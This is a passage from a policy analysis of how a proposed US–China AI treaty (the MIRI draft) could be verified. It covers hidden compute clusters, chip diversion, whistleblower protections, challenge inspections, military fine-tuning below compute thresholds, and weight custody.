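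Armed forces can generate their own power too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of some aircraft carriers' reactors. A state with such reactors could run a large cluster without using the public grid. It would still have to remove the heat, but a coastal base might release it into the sea. Remote sensing may reveal that a state has dug a large bunker without showing whether it contains computers.

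The ban on "deliberate" concealment makes a violation depend on a government's purpose, which a definition based on computing power otherwise avoids. A government could say that it buried a building to protect it from bombs. If the treaty instead banned any construction that hid a covered chip cluster, the government's motive would not matter.

### Small sites and random visits

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculated how hard it would be to find much smaller clusters in the United States. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as twenty homes. Such a cluster would be conspicuous on its own electricity meter because very few businesses use power so steadily. Utilities already find loads of this size. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from power lines and customers' meters to locate cannabis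 farms that were stealing roughly 20 to 40 kilowatts each, and it reduced the theft by more than 80%.

An operator could instead put the cluster behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts for sixteen chips but fewer than a thousand for 2,048. If *k* of the *N* possible hosts conceal a cluster and inspectors visit *n* hosts at random, the chance of finding at least one cluster is roughly:

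Chance = 1 − (1 − *n* ÷ *N*)ᵏ

The MIRI draft allows 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) a year in each country. The table compares that number with the number of visits Parshall thinks are needed to catch a secret run within two years. The last column applies the formula to 40 visits.

| Secret run (FLOP) | Chips per site | Sites needed | Visits a year for a 95% chance | Chance with 20 visits a year |
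|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 16 | 13 | 24,112 | 0.2% |
| 10²⁶ | 16 | 131 | 2,649 | 2% |
| 10²⁷ | 16 | 1,313 | 267 | 20% |
| 10²⁶ | 2,048 | 1 | 329 | 6% |
| 10²⁷ | 2,048 | 12 | 77 | 51% |

Parshall notes that American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so a government could manage most of these inspection numbers within its own country. Twenty visits are far too few for a random search, so they are useful only if intelligence has already identified a site. Article X requires "credible information" before a visit anyway.

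Two years is also much too long under the MIRI draft's limit, since 2,048 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in under six days. Parshall's method also assumes that the meter readings are accurate, that the cluster uses grid power and that inspectors never overlook a cluster. A government hiding its own project could falsify the readings, and an ordinary military base would be a good place to hide it. The method is therefore better at helping a government find private violators than at reassuring its rivals.

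It could be more useful at declared sites. Parshall suggests comparing the power entering a site with the power its monitored chips use, which would help to expose a second cluster there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking data centre designs for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

### Chips missing from the records

Sales records can show that chips are missing even when nobody knows where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

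Smuggling accounts for some of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing capacity. Most of these chips may well be in commercial data centres, but the records are not enough to confirm that.

ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* examines thousands of procurement documents published by the Chinese armed forces and finds that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. The military would presumably stop publishing such documents if the purchases broke a treaty. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* describes another source of evidence, location trackers that American authorities secretly placed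 in some suspicious shipments. China has less opportunity to trace American military chips this way because American companies design most of them.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates with 80% confidence that China would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity by diverting chips, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate comes from the group's *AI 2040* scenario, as quoted in the discussion of its *Additional research for Plan A*. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before a deal and that both governments act competently.

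The estimate comes from the group's own modelling. The group calls the results a best guess and says its members had different intuitions. The figures also describe how much China could divert, not the chance that a project would stay secret afterwards. The scenario's middle estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is for a future with far more chips. The same percentages of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would be 20,000 to 280,000. Even 20,000 could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in 14 hours, but they would take about two months to reach 10²⁶ operations. A higher limit would therefore give investigators time to follow up a weak lead.

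### People who know about the project

Human sources have exposed major secret weapons programmes. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, recount that defectors revealed the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons, and that an Iranian opposition group made Iran's secret nuclear work public in 2002. IAEA inspectors followed up on the disclosure about Iran and found violations.

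A secret AI project also needs people with rare skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Under Article IX of their draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and track where they work. If twenty specialists left their jobs for unexplained government posts, a rival would have good reason to investigate. Tracking job moves would work less well against a defence laboratory that already had its own experts. A researcher's own government may also supervise the interview, supposedly to prevent misconduct, and few people would expose a military secret in front of their employer.

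Whistleblowers could report violations to the agency. Article X protects anyone, including officials and contractors, who reports a violation in good faith, as well as family members at risk. It cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent the report, forbids dismissal or prosecution, and requires states to offer asylum and safe travel documents. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such protection. They also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that this could look like a reward for betraying one's country.

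These promises would be hard to keep at a military base. A government can restrict the travel of everyone with access to secrets before anyone reports anything, then claim the restriction is not retaliation. If it punishes someone for reporting, the complaint goes to the Executive Council, where the United States and China can each veto a finding against itself.

The draft's confidentiality rules also conflict. One paragraph of Article X requires the agency to protect a whistleblower's identity, but another requires it to give the United States and China "all information it receives" and forbids it to filter anything. If a Chinese officer reported a hidden cluster, the agency would have to pass the report to China. Investigators there might identify the officer from the details alone, and China would have time to move the chips. The disclosure requirement would also discourage American intelligence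 services from sharing evidence about Chinese bases. Drafters should exempt the identity of sources from this requirement and let the agency withhold a report from the suspected state until inspectors arrive.

Agencies may come to depend on human sources even more. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but fill the world with disinformation. If so, satellite pictures and intercepted messages will be less persuasive, and an informant's first-hand account will be worth more. The article also forecasts that counterintelligence services will use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources.

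### Getting inspectors into a suspected site

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but changed who can stop one.

| | MIRI draft, Article X | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Every member of the Executive Council must agree | None needed |
| How to stop a visit | One Council member objects | Three-quarters of the Council votes against it |
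| Access | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision | 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, then up to 108 hours before entry |
| Choice of inspectors | Both the accuser and the accused must approve them | The agency picks from a list agreed in advance |
| Annual limit | 20 in each country | None |

The first members of the draft's Council are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own military base, or an ally's, by withholding agreement. Adding members would make the problem worse because each would gain a veto.

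Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a visit goes ahead unless 31 of the Council's 41 members vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so an accused state needs 31 other governments to block the visit.

That rule can't be copied unchanged into a treaty with a two-member Council. If neither China nor the United States could vote on inspections of its own bases, each would decide alone whether to inspect the other's. The limit of 20 visits already restricts harassment, so each country could have an automatic right to 20 visits a year, without a vote. A larger panel that excluded the states involved could decide requests from or about other countries.

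Letting governments approve inspectors gives them a second veto, because a government that had lost the vote could still reject every name proposed. The draft has the agency keep lists of approved inspectors but does not say that approval is final. It should forbid objections to inspectors once someone has requested a visit.

The 24-hour deadline is strict, but it begins only when the Council calls for the inspection, and the Council has no deadline for doing so. If the accuser first uses the draft's dispute procedure, the accused government has five days to explain itself. Officials may watch the site and search departing vehicles only during the final 24 hours, which is too late if trucks removed the chips on the second day. The right to watch the perimeter should start when the accuser requests an inspection.

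States may leave even good inspection rules unused. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection. A government that makes an accusation risks exposing its sources, being wrong in public and receiving a similar demand in return. Access can also end when relations deteriorate. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

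### Three inspections or seven

Agreeing on the number of visits can be as hard as agreeing on access. In 1963, the dispute was over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so visits would have settled some doubtful cases, but they would also have given the visitors a chance to spy. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Daley stresses that no technical expert had calculated either one.

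The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, but the gap of four visits gave opponents on both sides a simple number to attack, and no complete ban followed.

The MIRI draft could run into the same trouble, as its commentary gives no reason for choosing 20. An American general might object that 20 would make spying too easy, while a Chinese general might say that a country with thousands of military sites needs 200. Both powers would have to agree to any later change. Daley expects progress in AI to make the dispute harder to settle, because better analysis would help inspectors detect violations but also infer more of the host's secrets from the same visit.

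A number with a stated basis would be easier to defend. Parshall uses a standard result from the study of inspections, in which a rational government cheats only if:

Chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If a government values a secret model four times as much as it fears the penalty, the chance of detection must be at least 80% to deter it. The parties could estimate how many suspicious sites they expect each year and set the inspection quota high enough to reach that chance. They would disagree about the inputs, since nobody can measure what a secret model is worth to a military. A simpler improvement would be not to count visits that find a violation toward the quota.

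### When to request a visit, and what a refusal proves

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends combining methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses, because none is foolproof. Combining them works best when the signs they detect are independent. High power use and a large cooling plant both indicate the same heavy load, so finding the second adds little evidence.

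Suppose American analysts are studying a Chinese air base and initially think there is a 1% chance that it hides a large cluster. They can update this estimate by judging how many times more likely each new sign would be if the cluster existed than if it didn't. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

| Evidence, in order of arrival | Times likelier if the cluster exists | Resulting chance |
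|---|---|---|
| Starting suspicion | | 1% |
| New cooling plant for a 15-megawatt load | 10 | 9% |
| 12,000 missing chips traced to a nearby depot | 10 | 50% |
| A technician describes the cluster | 5 | 83% |

The cooling plant alone would not justify a request, because it could serve a radar laboratory or a data centre full of ordinary processors. Together with the chips it would, because they link the site to AI. A reasonable rule would be to request a visit when two independent kinds of evidence point to the same place and at least one of them concerns AI chips or AI staff. A detailed account from an insider could be enough alone if analysts could confirm parts of it. A government allowed only three visits a year instead of 20 would probably wait for the technician.

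A covered chip cluster missing from the register is a violation whatever it computes, so inspectors would not have to prove that anyone had trained a model, and the host would still be in violation if it wiped the disks. The base could not easily move 12,000 H100s, which fill 1,500 eight-chip servers, past a watched gate in 24 hours. But a cluster of 24 chips fits in three servers, and one van could take them away before the watchers arrived.

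The better managed access protects unrelated military secrets, the more incriminating a refusal by China would be, because an innocent government would have less reason to refuse. Suppose the probability of guilt starts at 50%, and a guilty government would refuse nine times in ten. If an innocent government would refuse three times in ten to protect its secrets, a refusal would raise the probability of guilt to 75%. If better protection cut that refusal rate to one time in twenty, a refusal would raise the probability to about 95%.

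Past weapons inspections give some reason for caution about treating obstruction as proof of a violation. North Korea refused a special IAEA inspection in 1993 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s, but American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion.

Under the MIRI draft, China could veto an inspection without breaking the treaty, because the duty to admit inspectors begins only when the Council calls for a visit. The United States could then propose a narrower visit under managed access. If China rejected that too, it would be much harder to believe that it was only protecting other secrets.

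## Military adaptation of models below the thresholds

Armed forces could do a lot with AI without hiding anything or exceeding a compute limit. They could fine-tune an existing model (train it further on their own data), run it for as many users as their chips could serve, connect it to sensors or weapons, and train small models for single tasks. A treaty that defines its authority by computation would not cover most of this. That is a serious gap if the treaty is meant to restrain armies. If it is only meant to prevent dangerously capable AI, the gap matters only where a small amount of extra computation could make an existing model dangerous.

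### The arithmetic of fine-tuning

Suppose an army fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on one billion tokens of manuals and reports. By the usual formula, this takes:

6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 1/24 of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP. The sixteen H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored would complete the training in about seven hours. Article IV(3) allows runs of this size "without oversight or approval", so the army would not have to report it.

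The same formula shows how much text a developer could use before a duty applied.

| Parameters used on each token | Tokens before a report is due (10²² FLOP) | Tokens before the post-training ban (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.7 trillion | 17 trillion |
| 7 billion | 240 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| 70 billion | 24 billion | 240 billion |
| 405 billion | 4.1 billion | 41 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1.7 billion | 17 billion |

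Few armies have that much text on any one subject. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes a collection of more than 4,300 unclassified US Army publications, about 80 million tokens in total. A developer could train a 405-billion-parameter model on all of it fifty times before a report was due. The first row also covers small models trained from scratch, so an army could train a one-billion-parameter model on 1.7 trillion tokens without having to report it.

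The table is less useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces its better attempts. The model generates its own training data, so the amount of computation does not depend on how many documents the army has.

### ChatBIT and its American counterparts

The best-known military adaptation is ChatBIT, a Chinese model designed to answer questions for intelligence work. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model released by Meta, on about 100,000 military dialogues collected online. According to The Japan Times (2024), the researchers' institutions included two under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese armed forces' leading research body.

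If each dialogue was 1,000 tokens long and the researchers trained on the set three times, the training took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/400 of the monitoring threshold. Sixteen H100s could do this training in 25 minutes.

ChatBIT's claimed improvement over Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot built on the same Meta model, is modest. It scored 2.4 points higher on a measure called BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three similar measures. These measures compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer, so they are weak evidence of whether an analyst could rely on ChatBIT. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) mentions a claim of roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance, but that claim is about Vicuna, not ChatBIT. According to OODA Loop, the researchers did not say whether ChatBIT had entered service.

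Meta's licence prohibited military use, but this did not stop the project. Fortune (2024) noted that Meta was promoting Llama for American national security a few days after the news broke.

The US Army's own version is TRACLM. For its third generation, Ruiz and Sell fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. They trained it on about 500,000 questions and answers that a larger model had generated from the Army publications, mixed with 300,000 general ones. Training took 26 hours on one workstation with four A100s, the H100's predecessor. At peak speed, those chips could have performed at most about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations in that time.

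TRACLM, a fine-tuned Mistral model, averaged 69.2% on five Army tests and two general ones, compared with 62.7% for Mistral's own chat version. But on questions from Army courses and officer exams, Meta's general-purpose Llama 3, which is only slightly larger, scored 72.9% to TRACLM's 69.9%. An army may therefore gain as much by switching to a newer general model as by fine-tuning an older one.

In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) at an American company fine-tuned OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, gpt-oss-20b, on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. They say the resulting model matches GPT-5, then one of the world's leading models, on military tasks while running on a laptop. Across four tests, each run at three levels of reasoning effort, it beat GPT-5 three times, lost twice, and showed no significant difference in the other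 seven comparisons.

These results only weakly support the claim of parity. Three of the tests had fewer than 450 questions, so they could miss large differences. On the combat-medic test at medium effort, EdgeRunner made 32% more errors than GPT-5, and the result still counted as a tie. Three of the four tests also came from an adapted version of the automated process that produced the training data. This may have favoured EdgeRunner, although Army officers checked the questions.

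This run was probably below the monitoring threshold too. Training made ten passes through the company's records. If every record had filled the 4,096-token training window and every parameter had been used for every token, the total would have been just under 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the real figure is probably far smaller. The company also carried out more than 40 full training runs to search for good settings, or hyperparameters. The MIRI draft counts "large-scale hyperparameter searches" as training but does not say how large a search has to be.

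Newer military models start from much stronger ones. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judges that the Chinese armed forces and defence industry are probably prioritising models fine-tuned for intelligence work. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* describes an American plan, reported in March 2026, to train copies of companies' models in a secure data centre. Until then, models could process classified material but not be trained on it, according to The Decoder, and the Pentagon intended to test the training on unclassified data first. By September, Vincent was reporting early deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models". The size of these training runs is not public. A model that used 405 billion parameters on each token could be trained on four billion tokens of surveillance reports before the MIRI draft required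 anyone to report the training.

### Running models and connecting them to weapons

Limits on training do not apply to running a finished model, even when that takes far more computation than fine-tuning. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, gives the number of people using the Pentagon's unclassified platform by July 2026. Suppose each of them sent 24 messages a week, which was the average for ChatGPT users in mid-2025. FitzGerald and colleagues estimate that a typical exchange involves about 13,500 tokens, including documents and earlier conversation. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 70-billion-parameter model would use:

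2 × 70 billion × 1.7 million × 24 × 13,500 ≈ 7.7 × 10²² FLOP a week

In 13 weeks, that would add up to 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. None of it would count towards the limit, because running a model does not change its parameters. It would take about 130 H100s at 50% utilisation, and probably more in practice. The chips would therefore have to be in a declared facility, where the agency would confirm that they were not training a large model. The agency would have no authority over how many soldiers used the model or what they asked it.

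The same would apply to classified networks. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May that eight American companies had agreed to put their frontier AI on these networks "for lawful operational use". According to Engadget, American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and in an attack on Iran. If those reports are right, an existing model was useful in major operations before the Pentagon had trained any models on classified data.

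Connecting a model to a weapon also does not count as training. Cheung describes an experiment at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned defence company, in which Llama 2 chose settings for jamming enemy radar and smaller programs made quick tactical adjustments. In simulation, this setup raised the score for successful jamming by about 25% to 31%. The smaller programs needed training, but training such programs usually takes far less than 10²² FLOP.

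The MIRI draft is not meant to stop militaries from adapting models below its thresholds, because a program that only jams radar does not bring anyone closer to superintelligence. Article VIII permits application-specific research and does not exclude military applications. The treaty would do very little to prevent AI from making wars faster or easier to start, even if every state obeyed it.

### Could a small run make a model dangerous?

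The gap would matter much more to the treaty's own aim if post-training or heavy use could secretly give dangerous abilities to the existing models that the MIRI draft leaves in use. MIRI acknowledges "many uncertainties" about how computation used for post-training or for running a model affects its performance. The estimate that improvements after the main run can have the same effect as 5 to 30 times the original training computation indicates the rough scale, but it covers many techniques and does not show how much each extra operation improves performance.

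EdgeRunner compared two fine-tuning runs that differed only in length. One went through the company's records once and the other eight times. At medium reasoning effort, the model from the longer run made about 2% more errors on the 5,000-question military test, which is within the margin of error. Eight times the computation therefore produced no measurable improvement on this test, although FitzGerald and colleagues still recommend five to ten passes.

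Longer reasoning helped more on some tasks than others. On the same military test, EdgeRunner made 14% fewer errors at medium effort than at low, but high effort reduced errors by only another 1%. Those questions mostly test knowledge of military publications, and a model that has not learned a fact usually cannot work it out by reasoning for longer. On difficult science questions, the original gpt-oss-20b made about a third fewer errors at high effort than at low.

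These results come from one small model and do not cover abilities such as designing a pathogen or automating AI research. They suggest that fine-tuning a small model on documents soon stops helping, but they do not establish an upper limit on how much reinforcement learning could improve a frontier model.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before answering, is a rough example of larger post-training. The company DeepSeek made it by training DeepSeek-V3 further. Scher and colleagues put the training computation at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. Both numbers are rounded, but the difference suggests that the extra training took more than 10²³ FLOP. If so, the draft's limit on post-training would have prohibited it. A state repeating it today might need less computation, because methods have improved.

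The danger of a small training run depends heavily on the model it starts from. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, even if it is harmless as released. On that definition, if an army could make a model capable of such harm with seven hours of fine-tuning, the treaty had already failed by allowing the model to exist. The remedy would be to ban such models earlier or control who has them, because no workable limit on fine-tuning would catch so short a run.

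Researchers disagree about whether today's models are close to that point. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed progress toward superintelligence much just by being run. MIRI was more worried about the near future. It noted that AI companies could no longer rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and thought it plausible that AI would conduct frontier AI research on its own within a couple of years. The models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than those of August 2025, so negotiators would have to reassess whether it is safe to let everyone keep using them.

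### Capping post-training and approving techniques

The MIRI draft's main protection is its separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. The cap would stop training on the scale that DeepSeek-R1 seems to have needed, but it is about 240 times the size of the fine-tuning run in the first example, so an army could still teach a model military jargon.

The definition covers military adaptation well because it counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, whatever the developer calls it. Ruiz and Sell, for example, describe the first stage of training an earlier TRACLM model as "continued pretraining". Without this rule, an army could argue that such a stage fell under the higher limit of 10²⁴. The draft should also count the computation used to generate text during reinforcement learning, since that may be most of the total.

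The cap itself requires little extra intrusion. Inspectors who already count training operations at declared sites would apply a lower limit to runs that start from an existing model. They would need to know whether a run started from one, but not what the army was training the model to do.

Lowering the cap far enough to catch ordinary military fine-tuning would be much more intrusive. A single H100 could complete a run the size of ChatBIT's in under seven hours. The agency would have to monitor individual workstations in every military office, university and hospital to detect such a run. It would learn a lot about harmless work and still struggle to find one prohibited run among millions of legal ones.

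The draft's list of approved techniques for runs above 10²² FLOP would not obstruct most military work, because it would presumably include standard fine-tuning methods that existed before the agreement. The list is useful for catching a new method that gets much more ability from the same computation. Scher and colleagues regard such an advance in fine-tuning or in running models as a major risk to the agreement.

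To enforce the list, inspectors have to read the training code. The draft's definition of methods also includes how developers select and generate data. Ruiz and Sell, like FitzGerald and colleagues, used other models to turn documents into questions and answers, so inspectors would have to examine that step too. They would not necessarily need to read classified documents, because an army could demonstrate its data-generating program on unclassified documents, and the agency could then confirm that the same program had processed the classified ones.

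The text is inconsistent about methods that improve a finished model without changing its parameters. The definition of frontier methods excludes them, giving prompting as an example, but the commentary on Article VIII says that the research ban must cover advances in running models as well as in training them. Drafters should decide whether the ban covers these methods. A ban on better prompting would be almost impossible to enforce, but an exemption for every new way of running a model could exempt the advance that Scher and colleagues fear.

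### Monitoring what models do

If a dangerous model already exists, limiting training is no longer enough, and the agency has to monitor inference. Barnett writes that monitors could either look for prohibited work, such as designing biological weapons or conducting AI research, or check that chips run only approved models.

Looking for prohibited work means examining what people ask a model and what it answers. AI companies already do this to detect attempts to make biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues doubt that the companies' monitoring is comprehensive. On a military network, the questions might concern tomorrow's targets or the identity of an informant, so this remedy would intrude further into military operations than any other discussed here. An automatic filter behind an information barrier could report suspected violations and nothing else, but both sides would have to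 trust the filter, and each false alarm could lead to a dispute over whether inspectors may read the secret conversation.

Checking for approved models is much less invasive. An army would register a digital fingerprint of each model, and the agency would verify that the chips were running a registered model. The agency would learn which models the army used, but not what it used them for.

This check would also affect small fine-tuning runs, because any change to a model's parameters changes its fingerprint. An army that fine-tuned a model on its own equipment would have to register the new version before running it at a declared site, so the agency would find out about a run too small to require reporting under Article IV. But requiring full approval for every version could overwhelm the agency, since one developer may produce dozens while testing settings.

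A sensible compromise would sort versions by the model they came from. Small models and their descendants could be registered automatically. A version of a frontier model would need a test of dangerous abilities, carried out at the military site, and only the result would leave the site. This would direct scrutiny to the models that a small amount of training is most likely to make dangerous. Armed forces would still object to rivals learning how often they updated their best models, and a test might reveal some of those models' abilities.

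Neither kind of monitoring would cover models run on unmonitored chips. FitzGerald and colleagues measured 23 tokens a second when running gpt-oss-20b on a MacBook Air, and 262 on a desktop graphics card. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilisation could in theory process nearly ten billion tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model. FitzGerald and colleagues estimate that a multi-step task such as researching an intelligence briefing takes about 650,000 tokens, so the sixteen chips could complete some 15,000 such tasks a day. Real systems would manage fewer, because chips are often idle while data loads from memory.

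Barnett hopes that dangerous amounts of inference would need large, monitored clusters. That hope is reasonable, therefore, only if dangerous uses require more than thousands of such tasks a day. If fewer were enough, the agency would have to lower the limit of 16 H100s and supervise many more ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. This is a strong practical argument for acting before dangerous models exist.

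### Controlling copies and weapons

Another approach is to control who holds a model's weights. A treaty could require the weights of the most capable models to stay in guarded facilities, with each copy registered and each transfer approved. Users could still send questions to the model but could not copy the weights and train the model further. Inspectors would need to check the facilities' storage devices and network connections, but not users' questions.

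Custody comes too late for models that developers have already published, because nobody can recall every copy. LLaMA-13B, for example, takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Custody also does little for existing private models, because nobody can verify that no stray copies remain. It is therefore most useful for new models, if it starts when training begins.

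A custody rule that kept frontier models in a few buildings would burden armed forces more by limiting where they could use the models than by making them disclose information. FitzGerald and colleagues want models on soldiers' own devices because in wartime an enemy may destroy a data centre or cut the connection to it. Under the rule, soldiers could not carry frontier models this way. An army might accept that for a planning model at headquarters but not for one that a unit needed at the front. The treaty could allow field copies of models below a stated level of ability, but somebody would have to test which models qualified.

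Rules on weapons would deal with ordinary military use directly. Scher and colleagues quote the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which prohibits states from using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. The ban applies regardless of how powerful the laser is or how much research went into it. A similar protocol on AI could, for example, forbid weapons that choose human targets without a person's approval. That ban would cover a drone with a tiny vision model as well as one connected to a frontier model.

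Such a rule would need no access to data centres, but it would be hard to verify. An inspector can recognise a laser designed to blind by its physical features. But a drone that waits for human approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. Investigators could ask for the drone's records after an attack, but those records might also show how the army found its targets, so even a government that had obeyed the rule could refuse to release them.

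## Answering the objections of sovereign states

Governments have argued before about an international authority whose powers would not depend on what a technology was used for. In March 1946, an American committee led by the diplomat Dean Acheson released a plan for atomic energy, written by a board of advisers under David Lilienthal. The Acheson–Lilienthal report observed that making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs require much the same plants. If nations ran those plants, inspectors would have to judge what each government meant to do with the product. The report therefore proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce bomb material, whatever the material was for. It would be a violation for anyone else to have an enrichment plant, even to make fuel for power stations. Nations would keep safer work, such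 as medical research with radioactive isotopes.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June, and Baruch made it harder to accept. Violators would face swift punishment, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The veto would stay.

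Moscow had good reasons to be suspicious of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The United States would have kept its bombs during the transition, while other countries opened their mines and stopped their weapons work. Most members of the authority would have been friendly to Washington, and without a veto the Soviet Union could not have stopped them from running part of its industry or voting to punish it. Stalin had also ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945 and might have refused any version of the plan. A UN commission approved it at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but nobody carried it out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

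| Term | 1946 plan | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | The authority does it | States ban the largest runs and let the agency monitor smaller ones |
| Equipment | The authority owns or controls it | Owners keep their chips, in monitored buildings |
| Safe work | Nations do it, some under licence | Nations do it without approval |
| Veto | None over punishment | The United States and China can each veto Council decisions |
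| Timing | The United States disarms last | Both powers stop large runs together |
| Punishment | Swift, with the details left open | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |

The MIRI draft drops the terms that Moscow resisted most, but this makes the agency's job harder. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, call the older approach an "International Monopoly" and think governments should consider it again for AI. Monitoring would be less invasive under this approach, though it might weaken national sovereignty. An agency that ran every large cluster itself could treat any other large cluster as a breach. If armies keep their chips, the agency has to check what those chips are doing.

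### Inspection as a cover for espionage

Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Besides inspections of data centres, Article IX of their draft suggests placing American and Chinese auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from banned research, and these could easily include defence laboratories.

The draft's main answer is to let each power do its own checking. Under Article X, the United States and China each run an independent verification effort that builds on their existing intelligence services, so neither has to rely on an international staff. The agency also gives both of them everything it learns. Managed visits and sealed sensors could protect some of the unrelated secrets at military sites.

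Two parts of the text would make spying easier than necessary. The definition of national technical means includes "cyber" capabilities, and Article X forbids parties from interfering with one another's technical means. If American engineers found Chinese monitoring software in a military network, China could argue that removing it broke the treaty. Article X requires such monitoring to respect "generally recognized principles of international law", but states disagree about how those principles apply to hacking. A drafter could protect satellites and other remote sensors while leaving every state free to expel intruders from its computers.

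The rules on access to models also conflict. Under Article XIII, parties will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. But the agency can obtain copies of a model during monitored training, and Article X requires it to share what it receives. China could therefore request an American military model under Article X, and the United States could refuse under Article XIII. The treaty should state that Article XIII prevails.

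With these changes, the United States and China could probably accept the remaining risk under a treaty with a high training limit, which needs only light checks, because they already spy on each other and both would learn something useful. The objection is much stronger for France or India, because the agency would pass their information to the two powers without giving those countries anything comparable in return.

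### Self-defence and the right to leave

Some governments will say that no treaty can limit how they defend themselves. The UN Charter recognises an inherent right of self-defence, but states have often agreed to give up particular means of defence. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, may not use nerve gas even against an invader. The legal objection is therefore weak, although a government may still fear being unable to respond if circumstances change.

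Arms-control treaties usually address that fear with a right to withdraw. Article XV of the MIRI draft uses the standard wording, under which a party may leave on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year's notice, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

Article XV also requires a state, before leaving, to place all its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under control that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this condition goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The United States would have to give up or disable most of its roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, including those in El Capitan. At the 2025 price of an H100, the full stock would be worth more than $400 billion. Even after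 a state had met the condition and left, other states could still use sanctions or force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

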